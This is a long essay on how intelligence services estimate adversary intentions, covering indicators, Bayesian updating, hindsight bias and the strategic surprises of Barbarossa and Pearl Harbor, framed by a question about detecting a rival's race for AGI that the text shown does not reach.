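# Intelligence estimates of adversary intentions: the record of strategic surprise, and whether a decision to race for AGI could be detected

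## Intentions, capabilities and warning

An intelligence estimate is a government intelligence service's written judgment about something it cannot know for certain. The hardest estimates concern the intentions of a rival state's leaders, which include both firm decisions and plans that depend on events. Governments have often misjudged intentions despite having good information about the rival's forces. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor later that year and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 all surprised governments that had been watching the attacker closely, and historians and former analysts still disagree about why. A newer question is whether a government would notice a rival's decision to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Understanding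 both the old cases and the new question requires a few distinctions that intelligence officers developed for armies and missiles.

### What an estimate is

In the United States the main form is the National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, which now produces them, describes them as the intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgments on national security, covering likely future events and their implications for US policy. When a question is urgent and narrow, the agencies write a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) at short notice. The first estimate in the series dates from the autumn of 1950. Knight's *National Intelligence Estimate* traces the practice to failures such as not foreseeing North Korea's invasion of South Korea that June, which took both the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and military intelligence completely by surprise.

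An intelligence estimate is, in effect, the work of a committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010), officials first circulate terms of reference that define the main issues and assign the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it together, sometimes at great length, and the heads of the agencies then consider the result. Participants who still disagree can record their dissent in a footnote, according to a declassified CIA paper on the procedure. The intended readers are the President, the members of the National Security Council and the task forces that advise them.

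As Zlotnick observes in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, intelligence officers work from incomplete evidence, so they hedge their conclusions with phrases such as "very likely" or "better than even chance". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, wanted such phrases to have agreed meanings. Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook on warning written in the early 1970s for classified use, includes a scale on which "probable" means 60 to 90 per cent and "improbable" means 10 to 40 per cent. On this scale, an attack described to a president as improbable may have a one in three chance of happening.

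### Capability and intention

A state's capability is what it is materially able to do. Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should judge an enemy's capabilities and not his intentions, and Grabo thinks the rule is sound for commanders in the field. In November 1950, US and allied troops in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border, presuming that China did not intend to intervene. They prepared no defence against its ability to do so, and the Chinese offensive nearly destroyed them. National leaders, however, want to know what a rival will do. After a surprise, they ask why nobody warned them and rarely complain about a faulty count of divisions.

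Grabo's examples suggest that capabilities can be as hard to estimate as intentions. Chinese deployments in Manchuria before the 1950 offensive were probably at least double most US estimates. In the 1950s American analysts considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. During the wars in Vietnam and Laos, North Vietnam plainly intended to keep supplying its units in the South, but the amount that got through was very hard to estimate.

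Grabo's more important claim is that capability is itself evidence of intention, and often the best single piece of evidence. States do not usually build up great combat power without expecting to use it. She asks readers to imagine, as an admittedly extreme example, the German high command in the spring of 1944 looking at the Allied armies massed in Britain and concluding that nobody could judge what the Allies meant to do with them. Most build-ups are smaller, and a government may assemble an army to frighten a neighbour into concessions. If the neighbour gives way, no attack follows, though on Grabo's view the intention to attack if necessary was real. A forecast of such a conditional intention is much harder to grade afterwards as correct or incorrect.

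Intentions and capabilities can also diverge for years. In their March 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that Xi Jinping does not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, the year by which the Pentagon believes Chinese forces would be ready to attack. The agencies' reasons were the risk of failure and the possibility of US intervention, according to Estonia's public broadcaster, citing Politico (ERR, *USA luureagentuurid toetavad Trumpi välispoliitilisi seisukohti*, 2026). Both reasons could weaken without any growth in China's forces.

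### Surprise and warning

Strategic surprise is the failure to foresee that a rival will take a major step. In a tactical surprise, the victim expects the step but is wrong about when, where or how. North Korea's invasion was a strategic surprise to Washington. The Allied landing in 1944 was a tactical surprise to the German high command, which expected an attack from across the Channel but misjudged the day and the beaches.

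Grabo also applies "strategic" and "tactical" to warning, in a slightly different sense. Strategic warning is an early judgment that an attack is probable, possibly weeks or months ahead, while tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving. Even good analysts most often go wrong on timing. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had deployed to the border on 7–8 May and waited there for more than three months, so a forecast of an invasion in May would have seemed mistaken by June.

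A signal is evidence of what a rival will do. On 3 October 1950, for example, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that their troops would enter Korea if US and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, and they later did. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant or suggests something else, such as the reports that kept US analysts worried about a Soviet move against Romania after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor made these terms familiar.

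An indicator is an observable event, such as a call-up of reservists, that is more likely if the rival has decided on a step than if it has not. Grabo uses the word only for an item on a watch list, and calls the news that the item has occurred an "indication". US agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948. Grabo writes that even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the listed events, that collectors observe a smaller fraction still, and that ticking off items has never by itself produced a warning.

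Warning time is the interval between believing that a rival has made a decision and that decision taking effect. On 15 November 1950, the US committee responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a view that Grabo counts as substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention in Korea. The offensive began eleven days later, on 26 November, and nobody had ordered the advance to stop. Grabo holds that warning does not exist until it has reached policymakers and they know they have been warned. By that test, the warning time may have been shorter than eleven days.

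Forecasters can miss a step that a rival takes, or raise a false alarm about one that it was not about to take. The attack in Korea in June 1950 was a miss, though Grabo insists that analysts who followed the indicators had forecast it and that no one believed them. A government can therefore miss what some of its own employees foresaw. A false alarm came in August 1969, after months of tension on the Sino-Soviet border, when several US intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month, and it did not.

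### Updating on an indicator

How far should an indicator move an analyst's opinion? Suppose that an attack follows in 2 per cent of months. Suppose also that a certain indicator, say a large unannounced call-up, appears in 80 per cent of the months that precede an attack and in 10 per cent of quiet months. Most people would call that a good indicator. Over a thousand months the counts come out like this:

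| | Indicator appears | Indicator absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack follows | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No attack follows | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The analyst who sees the call-up is in one of the 114 months in the first column, and an attack follows in only 16 of them. The probability is 16/114, or about 14 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer directly:

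P(attack | indicator) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

Seeing the call-up multiplies the estimated probability of attack by seven, but from a very low starting figure. Quiet months are so common that the tenth of them with a call-up outnumber the dangerous months with one. A more sensitive indicator would hardly help, since even one that appeared before every attack would raise the probability only to 17 per cent. Fewer false alarms would help a great deal. If the call-up occurred in 1 per cent of quiet months instead of 10, seeing it would put the chance of attack at 62 per cent.

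A second indicator, as strong as the first and independent of it, would raise the chance of attack from 14 per cent to about 57 per cent. Two reports of the same troop movement are not independent and count only once. The absence of an indicator is also evidence, and a month without a call-up lowers the chance of attack from 2 per cent to under half of one per cent.

So an analyst can have good evidence, reason correctly, write that an attack remains unlikely, and still be surprised by an attack about one time in seven. If analysts instead raise the alarm whenever the indicator appears, they give six false alarms for every true one, and officials stop listening. Neither policy is a logical error. Whether a 14 per cent chance of attack justifies mobilising depends on the burden of mobilising and the damage an undefended attack would do, which the arithmetic does not include.

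Real analysts do not have a thousand months of records to draw on. Insurers and weather forecasters work from long records of similar events, but each international crisis is to some degree unique, as Grabo points out, so the starting figure is somebody's opinion. These opinions can differ widely. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, by Fisk, recounts a CIA exercise during the 1969 scare. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six offices put the chance of a Soviet attack on China during September at 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 per cent.

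Each week after that, the analysts gave a new intuitive estimate of the probability of war. Separately, they listed the events that had influenced them and judged how probable each event would have been if war was coming and if it was not. A version of Bayes' theorem turned those judgments into a second estimate. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate stayed below the intuitive one throughout. Fisk notes that, since no war came, an official would have done better to follow the calculation.

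The absence of one war is weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that leaned towards low probabilities would have done well that month. Fisk claims little for it as a forecasting tool, but he valued it as a record of how each analyst weighed the evidence. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin visited Beijing in September, and the records showed that one analyst had treated the visit as a strong sign against war, while the analyst who had started at 85 per cent had treated it as irrelevant. Without the records, the two could only have accused each other of ignoring facts. Grabo, who was sceptical of the mathematics, agreed that breaking a problem into its indicators was useful, but she warned that analysts who dislike the way the figures are moving lower their inputs.

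### Five explanations of surprise

If an attack can seem unlikely even when the evidence is good, some surprises need no further explanation. The rest have five main explanations: too little evidence, wrong expectations about the rival, deception, leaders or organisations that block the truth, and a rival that had not yet decided to attack. Several can apply to the same surprise, and each should leave different traces in the archives.

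If a warning failed for lack of evidence, investigators should find little in the files that could have changed the estimate. Grabo doubts that this is common. She blames most failures on poor or incomplete analysis of material the agencies already held, and says that in every great warning crisis, relevant items have turned up that nobody had considered.

Analysts with wrong expectations have explained away evidence they already had. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA, described a "paradox of expertise". Specialists' picture of how a country normally behaves is right most of the time, which makes them slow to accept a break with the pattern. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why it was unlikely to fall soon when an aide suggested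 that he turn on the television. Mirror imaging is a special form of this error, in which analysts assume that a rival values, believes and reasons as they do.

Deception undermines the sort of updating described above, because a rival can hide real evidence, stage reassuring signs, or make alarming ones look routine. Grabo writes that to see through it, analysts have to throw out a whole body of apparently reliable evidence or read it in the opposite sense. She thought formal probability methods might even make analysts more vulnerable to deception.

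When leaders or organisations block the truth, someone has written the warning down, but it is either not passed on or has no effect when it arrives. Grabo describes a reluctance to alarm superiors that may grow with rank. Two recent American articles put the blame higher up. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, contends that the failure over Iran lay at each stage in the president's decisions, not in the analysis. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching US analysts to keep quiet. Both articles are polemics about the current administration, but the mechanism they describe is old.

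The remaining possibility is that the rival had not yet decided, in which case there was no decision for a spy to discover and warning time could not have begun. Only the rival's own records, if they are ever opened, can show when it made the choice. Davis's essay allows for something similar when it attributes failures to analysts who neglected their regular methods, managers who let better methods lapse, leaders who set them aside for political reasons, and, where no available method would have worked, history.

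### Hindsight bias

Anyone who tests these explanations already knows what happened in each case, and is therefore prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable than it was once one knows that it happened. Heuer (1999) collected the experimental evidence for CIA analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. In one experiment he describes (CIA, 1999), people read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and judged the likelihood of four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent, while readers told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent from the same account. Across six such experiments, people judged an outcome about twice as likely when they believed it had occurred, and telling them to ignore what they knew made little difference.

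Histories of surprise also distort the record, because far more people write about the 16 months in which the call-up preceded an attack than about the 98 in which no attack followed. Heuer thought hindsight bias might be impossible to overcome, but he suggested that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome, had it occurred, would have been predictable from the same information. The National Academies are more hopeful and cite a procedure that helped physicians make better use of what they knew.

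## Barbarossa, 1941: Stalin and the German attack

On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union with at least three million of its own soldiers and half a million from allied states, in an operation code-named Barbarossa. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and Joseph Stalin, the Soviet dictator, was keeping to it strictly. Soviet units had not taken up their firing positions. The invaders soon encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers and smashed the Soviet air force on the ground. Steury's (2006) review of *What Stalin Knew*, a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received during 1940 and 1941.

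Hitler decided to attack about half a year before the invasion. *The Russo-German Alliance* (Rossi, 1949) places the decision between late November and late December 1940, and Hitler's Directive 21 of 18 December set the attack for 15 May 1941. Soviet intelligence therefore had six months to discover a decision that had already been made.

### What Moscow received

The best-placed Soviet sources were in Berlin. In *Roundtable XX-30*, by Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues (2019), a set of reviews of Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, the political scientist Cynthia Roberts notes that Soviet military intelligence in Berlin reported the existence of Directive 21 ten days after Hitler signed it. On 25 April 1941 the Soviet military attaché there, General Tupikov, wrote that Germany counted the Soviet Union as another enemy and that the clash would certainly come within the year, according to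 Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*

On 16 June the state security service's Berlin station sent an emergency message. Pavel Fitin, who ran the service's foreign intelligence, recalled that it reported Hitler's final decision to attack on 22 June, and that Stalin sent for him on 17 June. Espionage History Archive published his account in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015). The military history site Weapons and Warfare, which carries a longer version of Kotkin's account, lists a report of 16 June with the date "June 22–25". If both refer to the same message, Fitin remembered a more exact date than it gave.

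Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had gained the trust of the German ambassador, who told him that war was inevitable. Sorge passed this on in a message of 20 June but did not say when the war would start.

Evidence from the border was more concrete. A fighter pilot on a reconnaissance flight reported that the German army was poised to invade. Soviet counterintelligence learned that German saboteurs had been told to report to any German unit on Soviet territory if the army crossed the frontier before they got back. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga telephoned to say that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing loading or unloading. Stalin let them go because he thought Hitler might use their detention as a reason for war.

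Britain learned of German troop concentrations by breaking German ciphers and told Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, about them without revealing its source. Maisky still reported on 21 June that he thought an attack unlikely. Sumner Welles, a senior US official, warned the Soviet ambassador in Washington early in 1941, according to Global Village Space.

The sources disagreed about timing. By 21 June, at least fourteen of the dates that agents had reported had passed, including 6 April, 20 May and 15 June, and Stalin took this as a reason to distrust the rest. Some of the dates may have been close to the truth when agents sent them, because Hitler postponed the attack after signing the directive. A spy who had read the directive itself would have been wrong by more than five weeks. Grabo's example of Soviet units waiting on the Czechoslovak border in 1968 shows the same problem.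 The season for an invasion was also running out, and Stalin expected to be safe for another year if Germany did not attack soon.

Steury cautions against taking all 87 warnings at face value, and thinks that Murphy accepted them too readily. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's trip to the Baltic coast in May 1941, when he visited two battleships, did not necessarily have anything to do with an attack. The German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich von der Schulenburg, who opposed the war, warned Soviet officials himself, which Steury calls bizarre. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt had an obvious interest in setting Stalin against Hitler, and Stalin had no particular reason to trust either of them. The 87 warnings were also not independent evidence, because one rumour could arrive through several channels, and German officials were planting some of the rumours themselves.

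### Why Stalin expected an ultimatum

Stalin expected war with Germany but questioned whether it would come in 1941. Kotkin sets out Stalin's reasoning in an essay that Anixneuseis reposted as *When Stalin Faced Hitler*. Germany had lost the First World War by fighting on two fronts, and Britain was still undefeated. Germany was also short of supplies and depended on Soviet deliveries, which an invasion would put at risk. The British and Americans wanted a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, so their warnings were suspect. Kotkin considers all of these premises true.

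Stalin still had to explain the German divisions on his border, and he decided they were there for blackmail. He thought Hitler would first demand Ukraine, the oilfields of the Caucasus, or passage for German troops to the Near East, and that he could then drag out the talks until it was too late in the year for Germany to invade. Stalin had himself made demands of Finland and negotiated before attacking it in 1939. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, another contributor to the roundtable, writes that Stalin saw Hitler "in his own mirror image", which is mirror imaging in the strict sense.

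Other beliefs persuaded Stalin that precautions were dangerous. When German units in Poland overran the agreed dividing line in 1939, Hitler ordered them back, which angered his commanders. Stalin concluded that Hitler was reliable and that the generals were the ones who wanted war. He may also have been thinking of 1914, when the tsar's mobilisation set off Germany's. He therefore worried more about an accidental war than a planned one, and he forbade Soviet aircraft to fly within six miles of the border. Roberts points out that this was the wrong remedy, because restraint may prevent an accidental war, but mobilising in response is the best way to deter a planned attack.

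Stalin was right that Hitler's main fear was a war on two fronts, but wrong to expect that this fear would keep him from attacking the Soviet Union. Hitler believed that Britain was trying to bring the Soviet Union into the war against him and that the United States might join as well. He wanted to defeat the Soviet Union before that could happen.

According to Gorodetsky, Churchill and British intelligence shared Stalin's ultimatum theory. They read the German build-up as a way to put pressure on him before negotiations, and did not fully grasp how likely a German-Soviet war was until the end of May 1941. Many British officials held on to the theory even after they had deciphered German war orders.

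### The German deception

Germany could not hide an army of that size, so its officials gave innocent explanations for it. One was that the troops had moved east to be safe from British bombing, and another was that they were there to conceal preparations for a landing in Britain. Stalin already believed that Hitler would finish with Britain first, and the landing story made even troops in Poland look like evidence for that belief.

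German officials also spread false rumours of coming demands. Propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels had his staff spread word that Hitler would soon ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told British contacts known to be indiscreet that he had drawn up the list of demands himself. Soviet agents reported such stories to Moscow. German sources also claimed that Hitler or the high command thought a war on two fronts would be suicidal. Stalin had no agent in Hitler's inner circle who could have exposed the deception.

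Murphy adds two secret letters from Hitler to Stalin, the second dated 14 May 1941, which he found in published Russian sources. In them Hitler attributes the German troop movements to British bombing and the planned landing in Britain, and gives his word of honour as head of state that Germany will not attack. If the letters are genuine, Hitler personally took part in the deception, but their authenticity is disputed. Steury finds them difficult to dismiss out of hand. HistoryNet's reviewer of *What Stalin Knew* thinks Murphy's brief discussion of them raises more questions than it answers, and suspects Murphy would have reached the same verdict on Stalin without them. The planted rumours are enough to establish German deception even without the letters.

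German officials kept up the pretence to the end. On 18 June the Soviet ambassador in Berlin, Vladimir Dekanozov, called at the foreign ministry. State secretary Ernst von Weizsäcker received him with a map of the Near East laid out, as if Germany's attention were on the British there. According to his diary, Weizsäcker worried mainly that Stalin would spoil the plan with a generous last-minute offer, but Dekanozov raised only minor matters.

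*Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), which Barton Whaley wrote with far less access to Soviet documents than Murphy had, argues that deception can work by making its target less confused. The Germans offered Stalin one false explanation that accounted for nearly everything his agents could see, and he grew more certain of it as the evidence accumulated. Wohlstetter had explained the surprise at Pearl Harbor differently, by the difficulty of picking out signals amid noise.

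A ruler who wants to extort territory also masses troops. Once Stalin took blackmail seriously, each new German division was about as likely if Hitler planned to blackmail him as if he planned to attack, so Stalin could no longer tell which to expect by counting divisions. He needed evidence that a blackmailer would be less likely to produce, such as merchant ships leaving port half-loaded or German troops clearing their own barbed wire. Such evidence arrived only in the last few days before the attack.

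### What truthful reporting cost

Murphy follows the careers of three intelligence chiefs. Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer who headed military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and he was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. Fitin, whose agents reported on the German plans up to the day of the attack, kept his post throughout the war but fell into disgrace afterwards. Subordinates could conclude from these careers that Stalin punished honesty, but three cases cannot show that he did, since he also had thousands of loyal officers shot who had never sent him a warning.

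Golikov's best-known paper is a report of 20 March 1941 on possible German operations against the Soviet Union, which Russia's Presidential Library lists under that date. According to Military Review, the reporting that March described three variants of the attack plan, one of them correct, and Golikov's paper contained a fourth that the site calls fantastic. General Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, later quoted the paper's conclusions in his memoirs. Golikov thought an attack most likely after Germany had defeated Britain or made peace with it, and he advised Stalin to treat talk of war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

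Golikov also undercounted the German forces in the east. In June he estimated that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain, a roughly even split that fit the convenient view that Germany was still busy in the west. About 154 German divisions were actually in the east, and allied troops brought the total there to around 200.

On the evening of 21 June Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, went to Stalin's office to tell him that another German soldier had crossed the lines and was warning of an attack within hours. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man as a provocation. Timoshenko said he believed the soldier. Both officers could see that Germany was about to invade, but when Stalin insisted otherwise they assumed he knew something they did not. Zhukov recalled that anyone who told Stalin he was mistaken risked being taken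 "to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police.

They left at 10.20 that night with an order to occupy the firing positions secretly and to disperse the aircraft before dawn, while avoiding any provocation. Most front-line units never received it. The memory of the German attack still fed Soviet fears of a surprise attack in the early 1980s.

### Who was to blame

Murphy blames Stalin's personality, his gross errors of judgment and the system he had built. Steury agrees that Stalin's intelligence services did their work well and that the responsibility for ignoring them was "his and his alone". That seems right about the decision to keep the army off its guard, but it doesn't explain the whole disaster, because the high command also made a serious mistake. Roberts shows that Soviet planners expected several weeks between the outbreak of war and the clash of the main forces, although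 the German campaigns in Poland and France had shown otherwise. They had also placed most of the army near the border, where it was ready for offensives but exposed to encirclement.

Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* (1999) describes Stalin's foreign policy as rational and level-headed, rooted in the interests of the old Russian state. Haslam (2000) rejects this in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*. He asks how a rational leader could have destroyed most of his officer corps while Hitler was rising, or gutted his foreign intelligence so badly that it had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. He also stresses that subordinates were afraid to question Stalin's assumptions. The British evidence favours Gorodetsky up to the spring of 1941, because British intelligence made the same mistake as Stalin without a tyrant to fear. By June it favours Haslam, because British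 intelligence had begun to revise its view, while the people in Moscow who might have persuaded Stalin to do the same were afraid to try.

Kotkin disagrees with Murphy about the quality of the evidence. He writes that almost everything on Stalin's desk on 21 June was hearsay, and some of it was obviously false. Even the best Soviet sources reported both that war was coming and that Hitler would make demands, and if he was going to make demands, there might be no war. Stalin was right to complain that his intelligence was full of disinformation, but he could not tell which parts were false and applied the word to whatever he did not want to believe. This is the most convincing of the accounts, because it explains how an able man could read so many warnings and reject them. It does not excuse him, since even a modest chance of an attack would have justified dispersing his aircraft, and only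 his dread of provoking Hitler weighed against doing so.

The former Soviet intelligence officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov claims in *Icebreaker* (1990) that Stalin was about to attack Germany and that Hitler struck just in time. He points to the massing of Soviet troops on the frontier and to an army doctrine that favoured rapid offensives. According to *The Icebreaker Controversy* (1999), the thesis has appeared in some eighteen languages and has academic defenders, but most specialists reject it. When Zhukov and Timoshenko proposed a pre-emptive strike, Stalin reportedly asked whether they had lost their minds. The German general staff did not fear a Soviet attack. Its chief, Franz Halder, remarked that the Russians could not be expected to do Germany the favour of attacking.

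Suvorov's evidence has a simpler explanation. The Soviet army deployed according to its offensive doctrine, while Stalin, who was trying to avoid war, seems to have seen the troops on the border partly as a show of strength.

### Hitler and the Soviet tanks

Stalin wanted the Germans to know how strong he was, so he arranged for them to visit Soviet tank and aircraft factories and let German planes photograph his airfields and depots almost unhindered. The Red Army had about 25,000 tanks, three to four times as many as Germany, though only about 1,800 were modern heavy ones. Hitler was not deterred. The German general staff had watched the Red Army struggle against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and judged it huge but no match for a modern, well-led army. *The Icebreaker Controversy* quotes the historian Gerhard Weinberg, who doubts that accurate intelligence would have helped. The Germans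 had very little of it, and their contempt for Slavic peoples and euphoria over victory in the west made them unwilling to listen to anyone who thought the Soviets were stronger.

In Finland in 1942, Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that if anyone had said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. He claimed his army had already destroyed more than 34,000. He added that knowing the number would have made the decision harder, but he would have invaded anyway. By then he was a year into the campaign and had a strong motive to defend his decision.

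## Pearl Harbor, 1941: Japan's decision to attack a stronger power

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. Within hours Japan also attacked Malaya, Hong Kong and the Philippines, then an American possession. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes the raid as a flanking operation, intended to keep the American fleet out of action for about six months while Japan conquered Southeast Asia and its oil.

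Hardly anyone in Washington expected an attack on Hawaii, and for most of 1941 many senior officials did not believe that Japan would choose war with the United States at all. By late November most of that disbelief had gone. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, noted in his diary on 25 November that Roosevelt thought Japan might attack as soon as the following Monday. Two days later the Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The surprise on 7 December was therefore tactical, but the earlier disbelief had shaped American policy in the months when war might still have been avoidable.

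### What the codebreakers read

By the autumn of 1940, according to the Navy Department Library, US cryptanalysts had solved some of the Japanese Foreign Office's highest-grade ciphers. They called the most important one PURPLE, and a small group in Washington received the decoded messages under the name Magic. Roosevelt and Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, could often read Tokyo's instructions to its ambassador, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, before he acted on them.

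In these instructions Tokyo gave Nomura until November 25 to reach an agreement, then extended the deadline to the 29th, after which, it told him, "things are automatically going to happen". At the start of December it ordered several of its missions to destroy their codes and cipher machines. A reader of Magic could reasonably conclude that war was close.

Diplomatic messages contain only what a foreign ministry tells its ambassadors, and Japan's navy kept its plan from the diplomats. None of the decoded messages named Pearl Harbor as a target. The messages were incomplete even on general policy. On 2 July Japan's leaders approved preparations for war with Britain and the United States. By 8 July Washington had translated the summary of the decision that Tokyo cabled to its ambassadors, but the summary omitted those preparations.

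Japan's navy sent its operational orders in a separate code, later known as JN-25, and the Americans could read only fragments of it before the attack. The carriers sailed from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on 26 November and kept radio silence. American naval analysts, who followed ships by their radio call signs, lost track of them and thought they were probably in home waters. After the war, US Navy cryptanalysts decoded part of that autumn's backlog of intercepts and found messages that together pointed to an attack on ships at anchor.

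### Signals, noise and missing evidence

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is still the best-known explanation of the surprise. She used the records of the wartime and congressional inquiries to reconstruct what each office had known, and found many signals of the attack. She argued that officials missed them because they were mixed with far more irrelevant or misleading material, and that they look obvious only to someone who already knows the outcome. Secrecy also made the signals harder to recognize. The few people allowed to read Magic, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, saw them briefly and handed them back, and the commanders in Hawaii were not among those readers.

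On 24 September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. US intelligence had translated the request by 9 October. With hindsight it looks like a bombing plan, but Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships at Manila, Panama and the American west coast, and some officers thought that Tokyo merely wanted shorter reports. In January Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, had passed on a rumour that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor if relations broke down. Naval intelligence did not believe it. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, had barely begun to plan the raid then, so the rumour may have been right by accident.

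Most of the evidence that distracted Washington from Hawaii was true. *Recent developments in the Far East* (1941), an army intelligence memorandum of 27 November, reported that 24,000 Japanese troops had sailed from near Shanghai in the previous two weeks, in transports carrying 184 landing boats. These troop movements correctly pointed to Japan's coming invasion of Southeast Asia, but they made it harder to imagine a simultaneous attack thousands of miles to the east.

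On the same day General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, the heads of the army and navy, sent Roosevelt a memorandum headed *Far Eastern Situation* (1941). It warned that if the talks with Japan failed, Japan might attack the Burma Road (China's supply route from the south), Thailand, Malaya, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines or Russia's Pacific provinces, but it did not list Hawaii. Military Intelligence's *Brief Periodic Estimate of the Situation, December 1, 1941-March 31, 1942* (1941), which General Sherman Miles signed on 29 November, judged the occupation of Thailand most probable. The division's *Supplementary Brief Periodic Estimate of the Situation December 1, 1941-March 31, 1942* (1941) repeated that judgment on 5 December, two days before the raid.

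David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected Wohlstetter's explanation in a 1991 *Foreign Affairs* article, arguing that the failure was in collecting intelligence rather than analyzing it. No intercept mentioned a raid on Hawaii. The United States had no spies high in the Japanese navy, did not photograph Japanese ports from the air, and had assigned too few people to break the naval codes.

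The Army Pearl Harbor Board, whose 1944 reports appear in *Joint Committee Exhibit No. 157*, took almost the opposite view, holding that Washington had possessed a "reasonably complete disclosure" of Japanese plans and intentions. That is a fair description of the intentions, since by the end of November Washington knew that Japan would probably go to war, and roughly when. It does not fit the plan for Hawaii, and Kahn's argument is stronger there. Japan was nearly as likely to make the Honolulu request if it was only keeping watch on the American fleet as if it meant to sink it, so the request should have raised an analyst's estimate of the probability of a raid only a little.

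The commanders in Hawaii could have prepared for an attack even without intelligence about the target. In March 1941 the officers responsible for the islands' air defence, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, had written that the most likely and most dangerous attack was a raid by carrier aircraft, possibly at dawn. They based this on Japan's capabilities, in line with the old military rule for commanders in the field. After the warning of 27 November, the army command in Hawaii prepared mainly for sabotage and parked its aircraft close together to make them easier to guard.

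### Why Americans thought Japan would not fight

Dean Acheson, who helped enforce the economic sanctions on Japan as assistant secretary of state, wrote that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring "anything but disaster for his country". Record dates this remark to before Pearl Harbor in one place, but later quotes it as Acheson's recollection of the mood in 1941. Record also quotes Stimson, who thought that even ill-intentioned Japanese leaders would have "the good sense not to get involved" in fighting America.

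Stanley Hornbeck, Hull's senior adviser on the Far East, set out the reasoning at greater length in early September 1941 in *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations*. He was arguing against a proposed meeting between Roosevelt and the Japanese prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye. He wrote that Japan was "half whipped" in its war with China, could find easier wars nearer home, and was waiting for signs of a German victory that were unlikely to appear soon. He thought it also lacked the strength to attack the United States with any reasonable expectation of winning. He concluded that tension could continue indefinitely without hurting America much, and that an agreement would only help Japan out of its difficulties.

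In November a young diplomat, Charles Yost, suggested that the oil embargo might drive Japan to war out of desperation, and Hornbeck dismissed the idea. In a memorandum of 27 November, Hornbeck offered odds of five to one against war by 15 December (about a 17 per cent chance of war), three to one against war by 15 January (25 per cent) and even money on war by 1 March 1942 (50 per cent). Shortened versions of the memorandum wrongly apply the five-to-one odds to the whole period to 1 March. Hornbeck thought war as likely as not by March, so his mistake was mostly about timing, although people often cite the wager as an example of blindness.

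Army intelligence was less confident than Acheson. On 2 November its staff section, G-2 (1941), advised that Japan was reluctant to fight the United States but that its political and economic situation required action. In his estimate of 29 November, Miles ruled out a general settlement, or a Japanese break with Germany, unless Japan's ruling group fell. He also counted the American blockade among the main deterrents to a wider war. These judgments were in tension, because if Japan would not settle, the blockade gave it a reason to fight soon.

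Grew understood this, and in early November he cabled from Tokyo that Japan might make "an all-out, do-or-die attempt" to escape the embargo, even at the risk of "national hara kiri". Roosevelt had held a similar view since at least October 1940, when he told Hull that cutting off Japan's oil would force it to attack the Dutch East Indies.

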